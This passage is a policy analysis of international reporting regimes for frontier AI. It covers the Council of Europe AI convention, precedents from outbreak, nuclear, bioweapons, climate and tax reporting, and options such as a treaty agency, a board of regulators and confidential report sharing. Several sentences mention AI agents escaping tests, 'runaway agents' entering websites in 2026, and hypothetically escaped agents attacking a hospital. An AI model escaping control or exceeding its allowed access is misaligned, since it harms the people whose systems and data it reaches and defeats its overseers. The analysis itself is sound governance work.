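The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires states to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a state must "address" the risks either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The state declares its choice when it signs or ratifies the convention, and can change that choice at any time.

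Hoxtell calls this an opt-in, but it is slightly stricter because a state can't ignore private companies. However, "appropriate measures" could mean a licensing law or voluntary guidelines, and the convention doesn't specify which is enough. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly regretted that the convention doesn't cover public and private actors equally.

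The convention bans all reservations except one for federal states. Under that exception, a federal government can leave its states or provinces to handle matters within their authority, as long as it recommends the relevant provisions to them. Even with this ban, the declaration on companies gives governments much of the freedom they would have wanted from a reservation.

### What the convention requires states to report

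Article 24 requires each state to report on how it is applying the convention to public bodies and addressing risks from companies. The first report is due within two years of the state becoming a party, and later ones are due "periodically". States submit the reports to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states that have joined, which decides the reports' format. The Conference must adopt its rules by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so a single government could delay them.

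These reports would describe laws and policies, so a government could report fully and on time without naming a single frontier model or incident. The convention also requires states to ensure that AI systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented and that authorised bodies receive the information. A state could meet this duty with a law similar to the AI Act's documentation rules, but the convention sets no deadline and doesn't mention incident reports.

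Two other provisions could be more useful. One requires states to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI risks that arise in research and in the private sector. The other exempts research on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. This exemption is clearer than the AI Act's. If an agent escaped from a test and reached people's medical records, a government would struggle to argue that the convention didn't apply.

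States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope. Hoxtell reports that the United States argued for covering national security, partly to keep out governments that disregard human rights, but the European Commission had no mandate to agree.

### Why the convention isn't in force

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights opened for signature on 5 September 2024. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

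Five signatories have to ratify before the convention enters into force, and at least three must be member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it isn't a member. None of its 27 countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other European signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain.

Even quick ratifications wouldn't produce reports soon. If four more governments, three of them members, ratified on 15 January 2027, the convention would enter into force on 1 May 2027, the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The first reports would be due by 1 May 2029, more than four and a half years after the first signatures.

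Only three signatories have declared how they will deal with companies under the convention. The EU will use the AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The EU's declaration adds nothing to what developers already report to EU authorities.

Portfolio suggests that governments are slow to ratify the convention partly because this takes domestic work and partly because they don't want an international body to limit their choices on AI, especially if competitors stay out. Hoxtell expected enough ratifications for the convention to enter into force but thought American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

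The negotiators therefore weakened the treaty for a country that will probably not join it. In their defence, Britain, Canada and Japan had made the same demand and may still ratify. But future negotiators should be careful about giving up a reporting duty to get a country to sign, because signing alone does not produce any reports.

### Outbreaks and nuclear accidents

The International Health Regulations, in force in their current form since 2007, cover nearly every country. A government has to ask four questions about an unusual outbreak: is its health impact serious, is it unexpected, could it spread abroad, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making that assessment. Governments must always report a few diseases, such as smallpox.

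Nobody can calculate what share of outbreaks governments report, because there is no complete list of outbreaks. The regulations allow the WHO to use unofficial sources and oblige a government to respond to its questions, so it can start asking before it has a formal notification. It did this at the beginning of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. It asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received a reply on 3 January.

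The regulations contain no fines for late reports. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 created a committee on implementation, but it can't punish anyone either. Prompt reporting, however, can hurt a country's economy. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries began banning flights from southern Africa within days.

Governments adopted the nuclear convention in September 1986 because the Soviet Union had been late to report the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. The convention requires a state to notify affected countries "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of an accident that releases radiation across a border and could be significant for another state's safety.

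Such accidents are so rare that the share reported would mean little, but one failure to report is well known. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the most likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility and faced no penalty. The amounts measured in Europe were harmless, so it is debatable whether the convention required a report.

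### Biological weapons and climate

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Instead, its members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, and added vaccine factories to the list in 1991. The commitment to report is a political one made at a conference and doesn't appear in the treaty. The reports are due by 15 April.

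According to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), governments filed 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. By mid-August 2025, four months after that year's deadline, they had filed 101. The convention then had 189 members and no penalty for failing to file, and even the 2024 total amounted to only about 60% of the membership.

The reports that do arrive are of limited use. *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, draws on interviews with 53 experts and describes a lack of analysis and doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate. The public can read a report only if the government that filed it agrees, according to the United Nations' *CBM Report Submissions*. The Soviet Union filed reports in the late 1980s while running a vast secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted only in 1992.

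The form also hadn't changed since 2011, according to a United Nations briefing in August 2025, although governments have been able to file electronically since 2018. CBW Events reported that in August 2026 delegates were still negotiating possible changes. A form for frontier AI would almost always be out of date if nearly 200 governments had to agree to each revision.

Under the Paris Agreement, governments report every two years on their greenhouse gas emissions and progress towards their climate targets. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024, and fewer than half of the roughly 195 parties met the deadline. Some of the countries that missed it broke no rule, because the poorest countries and small island states can decide when to report. A committee takes up the cases of countries that miss a mandatory report, but it can only offer help and make recommendations.

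The earlier Kyoto Protocol was tougher. In April 2008, its compliance committee found that Greece's system for calculating emissions was inadequate and suspended the country from carbon trading. Greece fixed the problem and was trading again that November.

### Country-by-country tax reporting

Under all of these systems, governments report mainly on their own affairs. Country-by-country tax reporting collects information from multinational companies, so it is the closest model for frontier developers.

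Country-by-country tax reporting deals with a similar information problem. A company can sell most of its products in one country and book most of its profit in another with lower taxes, and each tax authority sees only the part in its own territory. In 2015, the OECD and the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on a common reporting template. A multinational company reports its revenue, profit, tax paid and accrued, capital, accumulated earnings, employees and tangible assets for every country where it operates. It also lists its subsidiaries and what each one does.

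The duty applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The OECD estimated that this would exempt 85% to 90% of multinational groups while covering about 90% of corporate revenue. Governments wrote the duty into national law for financial years starting in 2016 or later.

The parent company files one report with its home tax authority within twelve months of the end of the financial year. That authority automatically sends it to the other countries where the group operates, if they have an exchange agreement with the home country, normally within another three months. For a German group's 2026 financial year, Germany gets the report by 31 December 2027 and the other countries by 31 March 2028. These deadlines would suit an annual risk report but are far too slow for reporting incidents.

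The report helps officials decide what to investigate. If a subsidiary with three employees earns €200 million, they have a reason to ask why. They aren't supposed to calculate a tax bill from the report alone, so a company can't lose a tax case because of one crude figure in it.

If the parent company's home country doesn't require a report or repeatedly fails to share it, other countries can demand one from the group's local subsidiary. A government that stays out therefore doesn't protect its companies from reporting, and they may have to file in several countries. The United States never signed the multilateral agreement on exchanging these reports but uses bilateral agreements, so the system could include American companies without a new treaty.

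Governments also review each other every year. The reviewers check whether a country has the necessary law, exchanges reports on time, and keeps them confidential. They publish recommendations but can't impose fines.

Tax authorities first exchanged reports in June 2018, less than three years after the agreement on the template. More than 110 countries and territories now require them. The OECD's first statistics, for 2016, covered nearly 4,000 groups headquartered in 26 countries. These figures show that governments adopted the system quickly, but not what share of companies filed accurately.

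The reporting system has considerable gaps. A country receives reports only if it has the right agreements and can keep the data confidential, which excludes many poorer countries. Companies don't have to reconcile the figures with their published accounts, and some early reports double-counted profit by including dividends paid within a group.

The reports are also confidential, so journalists and researchers cannot check them. The EU has since added a separate duty to publish some of the information. For most companies, the first public reports are due by the end of 2026.

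A revenue threshold would suit AI less well, because a laboratory can train a dangerous model before earning much revenue. Security details are also more sensitive than tax data, so governments would be less willing to share a full Model Report with more than 100 others. The common form, the single filing and the right to demand a local report would transfer to AI much more easily.

### What went with fuller reporting

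| System | What is due, and when | Record | Consequence of a late or missing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations (2007) | Notice of an outbreak within 24 hours of assessment | No reliable rate | No fine, but the WHO can use other sources and demand a reply |
| Nuclear notification (1986) | Notice of an accident "forthwith" | Too few cases for a rate | None in the ruthenium case of 2017 |
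| Biological weapons reports (since 1987) | Annual report by 15 April | 106 in 2023, 113 in 2024, from up to 189 states | None |
| Paris Agreement | Report every two years, first by 31 December 2024 | Fewer than half on time | A committee can recommend steps |
| Country-by-country tax reports (from 2016) | Company report within 12 months of year-end | More than 110 countries and territories require them | National fines for companies, published reviews of governments |

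The entries in the record column measure different things, and five systems are too few to show which feature made the difference, but they do rule out some simple explanations. Legal force alone isn't enough, because the Paris reports are a treaty duty and still have large gaps, as do the reports on biological weapons, which are not a treaty duty. The tax template began as a political commitment and spread faster than many treaties.

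Reporting probably works better when the reporters are few and capable. The tax rules exempt most multinationals and mainly cover those whose accountants already have the figures. Under the climate and weapons reporting systems, nearly every government is expected to report, including some with hardly any staff for the work. Frontier developers are few and well staffed, so they are more like the multinationals covered by the tax rules.

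Greece's suspension is the clearest evidence that having money at stake helps. The tax system applies milder pressure by inconveniencing companies whose governments stay out. Access to a large market could have the same effect on a frontier developer.

Technical help seems useful but insufficient. Although developing countries can get international funding for their climate reports, many still missed the deadline, and help can't do much for a government that doesn't want to report.

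An AI reporting regime should copy the peer review used for tax. Tax reviewers examine each government's laws and information exchanges, whether or not it is doing well, and publish the gaps. Climate experts check only the reports they receive, so a country that files nothing is not reviewed.

Independent detection matters most for sudden events. It exposed Chernobyl, revealed the ruthenium release and gave the WHO its first sign of Covid-19, in each case before a government had sent a formal notice. AI has no equivalent of a radiation-monitoring network. In 2026, the outsiders who noticed runaway agents were mostly the owners of the websites and platforms that the agents had entered, and no treaty gives them an international body to report to.

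## Negotiating a regime beyond the EU

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for frontier AI. The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross certain capability thresholds. The leaders also wanted governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, according to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

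The 20 countries that signed include Germany, Spain, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but none is home to a leading developer. The United States, China, Britain and France didn't sign at the launch, and the statement is not binding (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

### Where governments and developers stand

In a speech to the UN General Assembly the next day, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He objected to international control, so there is still some room for governments to exchange information.

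That same week, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A channel between governments doesn't oblige any company to report, but it could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might otherwise mistake this for an attack by the US government.

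China has been more open than the United States to an international body. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. However, China presented the organization mainly as a way to coordinate rules and give developing countries access to AI, so it is unclear whether Chinese developers would have to report anything to it.

Seven weeks after the September statement, France hosted a meeting that produced a second text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Its signatories saw value in classifying incidents the same way, sharing information about them quickly and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration lists nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

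Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Only six governments and ten companies did, by Stanciuc's count. The French safety organisation CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair, because the text sets no deadline for incident reports and names nobody to receive them.

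The EU renewed its own push after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement more likely and is working through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opportunity but would take time. She was right to be cautious, because Congress can require American developers to report at home but can't negotiate an international agreement, and Trump remains president until January 2029.

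Developers have asked for international reporting too. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for rapid systems to report and classify incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, and ways for states to assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies have urged the US government to back an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

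OpenAI had gone further in June, when it called for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A company risks little by making such a request while no such organisation exists. These requests would still be useful in a negotiation, because a company that has publicly asked for incident reporting will find it harder to lobby against it.

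### A treaty with its own agency

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a new UN institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check states' declarations of their nuclear material. He left the form open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Norway's prime minister made the same comparison in News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix's *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026) notes that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention.

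*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would allow developers to train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit the models, the companies' security and their internal governance, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A developer would presumably report to the institute in its own country, which would share its findings with the others. The treaty would bind the states that ratified it, and each state would need a law to bind its developers.

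The threshold would be hard to agree on. Scholefield and colleagues found earlier proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. At the lower end, a treaty would cover a model with one billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^21 operations (6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^11). Many universities could train such a model, and an agency that had to read all their reports would have less time for OpenAI's. A reporting treaty should start near the EU's threshold of 10^25.

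The power to pause development also depends on tests that don't exist yet. Scholefield and her co-authors quote the UK AI Security Institute's statement that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. Researchers therefore disagree about who should have to prove what. Righetti, whom they cite, recommends designing tests that would persuade any policymaker that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that their models are safe. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to Miotti and Wasil's approach, since developers must justify a model's release in a Model Report.

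A treaty agency would have the strongest powers of all the options but would take the longest to create. Governments could move faster by negotiating its functions separately. They adopted the convention on notifying nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl, partly because it required little more than a prompt warning. A similar convention on AI incidents would fit Amodei's idea of narrow agreements, and governments wouldn't have to settle who may stop a training run.

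### A board of regulators

Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. The Financial Stability Board monitors the financial system, recommends standards and reviews whether its members follow them, but its decisions aren't legally binding.

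In an AI version, developers would report to their national regulators, who would compare their findings and agree on common forms. Only national law would oblige a company to file. Banking has a good precedent for sharing confidential information. Since 2013, supervisors of the largest banks have pooled data about them at a hub in Basel. Each supervisor collects the data from its own banks, so the banks don't have to report to a foreign authority.

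Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has also said the board would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). That goes well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which doesn't inspect banks. The AI board would need its own testers and a right of access to unreleased models, or it would have to rely on tests by national institutes.

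The main advantage of a board is that leaders can create one without a treaty. It could also start with a few members and admit others later. But a regulator without legal power at home can share only the reports that developers volunteer. The AI Office can demand documents and fine a company for false answers, whereas an institute that tests models by agreement depends on the developer's goodwill.

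Canada had not confirmed the board's launch by 3 December 2026. Solomon said that day that the world needed to set something up "very quickly", but when reporters asked whether the board would be created, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News (2026). Uuk reports that the civil-society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the EU to support the board.

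### Certifying countries

In 2023, Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and several co-authors proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. A developer would report to its national regulator. The organisation would check whether the country had adequate rules and enforced them, much as aviation auditors check how well a government supervises its airlines.

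Trade measures would make the system binding. Members would ban imports of goods whose production relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting specialised chips to it. A government that refused to regulate its developers would therefore harm its own exporters.

Checking a country's system is easier than certifying a model. Reviewers can establish whether a law exists, whether companies file on time and whether anyone has paid a fine. They don't need a copy of any model, which should reassure governments that worry about trade secrets and espionage.

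But the threat of trade restrictions works mainly against small countries. If the United States failed certification, European companies would have to stop importing products made with American AI, which now include a large share of software. This would badly hurt the EU, and Washington would probably retaliate with tariffs. Poorer countries might fail simply because they had no regulator yet, and then lose access to chips. At the UN, Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix report. A certification body would have to give such countries help and time to set up regulators.

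At the 2024 Seoul summit, Trager also argued for an international reporting regime that included compute providers, the companies that rent out data centres. Suppose a developer does half its training in France and half in another country, using 6 × 10^24 operations in each. Neither half exceeds the EU threshold, but the total of 1.2 × 10^25 does. Comparing the two providers' reports would reveal that total. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) acknowledges that cloud customers would worry about confidentiality and that governments would want exceptions for national security. Trager suggested reporting only metadata where possible, such as how much computing a customer used but not its purpose.

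### Recognising reports filed elsewhere

Under mutual recognition, a developer files a report with one regulator, and other regulators accept it instead of requiring a separate one. Each jurisdiction's own law still imposes the duty to report. The EU and the United States already rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, although the American regulator first assessed the inspectors of every EU country.

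California's law allows limited recognition of federal rules but not of foreign ones. The state's emergency services office can designate federal rules with equivalent or stricter incident reporting, and a developer can then follow those rules instead of the state's.

The Code of Practice and California's law overlap enough to make recognition of safety frameworks realistic. Both require a developer to explain how it defines dangerous levels of capability, which safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights and who inside the company is responsible. A company could write one document for both, with the sensitive details in a confidential annex for the AI Office. A framework written for the Code would probably satisfy most of California's requirements. It is less certain that a framework written for California would satisfy the Code, because California's law concentrates on catastrophic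 risks and doesn't require the Code's forecast of when the developer will reach the next risk tier.

Regulators would find it harder to recognise each other's incident reports. The attack on Hugging Face had to be reported under the Code but not, according to California's authorities, under the state's law. If the EU had accepted only incidents reportable in California, it would have received no report of the attack. Regulators should therefore agree on a common list of reportable incidents before they recognise each other's reports. The Paris signatories' interest in common classification is a small step towards such a list.

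### Sharing confidential reports

Regulators can also keep separate reporting duties and share the information they receive. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries where necessary, if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. These exchanges must also comply with relevant international and trade agreements.

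Sharing reports between regulators would be the quickest option, because the developer would still report under laws that already bind it and the regulators would need only a confidentiality agreement. If the AI Office received a report about an escaped agent, it could warn a British or Japanese authority the same day.

A foreign government might use a Model Report to help its own companies or its intelligence services. The agreement should therefore limit who may read a report and how they may use it, and require the sender to remove security details that the recipient doesn't need. Developers could also consent to an exchange case by case. In international mergers, companies already often sign waivers that let the Commission and the American competition agencies discuss their files.

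It is less clear whether the Commission could make such an agreement with California, because Article 78(5) refers to the regulatory authorities of "third countries" and doesn't mention states or provinces. California does exempt incident reports from its public records law, which would help it guarantee confidentiality.

| Option | Who reports to whom | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty agency | Developer to national institute, which reports to the agency or network | Ratification and national law |
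| Board of regulators | Developer to its regulator, which shares findings with the board | National law only |
| Certification of countries | Developer to its regulator, whose work an international body reviews | Trade measures against uncertified countries |
| Mutual recognition | Developer to one regulator, whose filing others accept | Each jurisdiction's own law |
| Confidential sharing | Developer to each regulator, and the regulators exchange reports | Each jurisdiction's own law, with a confidentiality agreement |

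Sharing and recognition don't rule out the more ambitious options. A board could begin with a few regulators that already exchange reports, and its common reporting form could later become an annex to a treaty.

### Whether it is worth starting without the United States or China

The leading developers are nearly all American or Chinese. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, an AI policy adviser said that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development. By contrast, the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing a model the week before, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Only the home government can easily question a developer's staff, inspect its data centres or find out about a model the developer never releases.

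The argument applies much more strongly to limits on development than to reporting. If OpenAI paused training and DeepSeek didn't, OpenAI would lose ground and the danger might remain. But when OpenAI reports an incident, the AI Office can warn the victims whether or not DeepSeek reports its own. Each report is useful by itself, so a reporting regime doesn't have to include everyone from the start.

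A regime can include American companies even if the American government does not join. Most of the leading ones have signed the Code, and the AI Act also binds those that have not. They accept this because they want to sell in the EU, which has about 450 million people. Adding Britain, Japan and Canada would raise that to around 680 million, so a developer that stayed away would lose more sales.

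Market access gives a coalition little leverage over developers that give their models away, which is a serious gap because several of the best Chinese developers do so. A coalition could also use the supply of chips as leverage, since the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips is based in the Netherlands. But threatening to cut off that supply would start a far bigger dispute than a missing incident report could justify.

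Some people inside the industry want the smaller powers to act. BetaKit quotes a policy advocate who had spoken to frontier-model staff at several American companies and said they didn't consider their government "a reliable, good-faith actor". This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it doesn't show how common the view is. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead called for an American-led coalition at the G7 summit that month, and Canada's prime minister reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

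Starting without the two largest AI powers is worthwhile as long as governments design the regime for reporting and don't expect it to control the pace of development. They should keep the form simple enough for an American or Chinese authority to adopt later. Britain could help when it chairs the G20, which includes both countries, in 2027. It intends to put AI at the forefront of that presidency, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

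### How US pre-emption would change the prospects

Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, matters abroad because the only American laws that require frontier developers to file safety incident reports are those of California, New York and Illinois. The White House has opposed such laws even in Republican states. In February 2026, it told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill then died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

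No federal attempt to override state laws has yet become a statute. This timeline draws on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Status or effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
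| December 2025 | Executive order | Set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | A request to Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 1 July 2026 | Draft policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Argues that conflicting state laws are already pre-empted; open for comment |
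| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House | Would bar new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
| 19 November 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Would let stricter state laws stand |

The revision changes the bill's requirements from a maximum to a minimum. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, also wants to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

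Industry wants one national rule. Matt Schruers of the technology association CCIA warned at a debate on 1 December that states could adopt conflicting definitions, which would cost small companies the most. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports all three positions. Schruers's concern about definitions is reasonable, but the FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, so few small companies would benefit from its pre-emption clause.

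The best result for an international regime would be a floor with a federal duty to report incidents. The AI Office would then have a US counterpart with similar information, and the two could exchange reports or agree on a common form. The worst result would be a ceiling with weak federal duties, because it could remove California's published frameworks and incident reports, and with them most of the overlap that mutual recognition depends on. The AI Act would still bind American developers in Europe, but the Commission would lose a public document it could use to check their confidential ones.

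If Congress passes nothing, the state laws remain, but the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for other binding agreements with foreign powers. California could still sign a non-binding memorandum with the Commission about forms and definitions.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to Lau and colleagues. They would still need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and two thirds of each chamber to override a veto by Trump. A strong federal minimum standard is therefore unlikely before 2029 unless Trump accepts it. The Commission should start working with California now on a reporting form that a federal agency could take over later.
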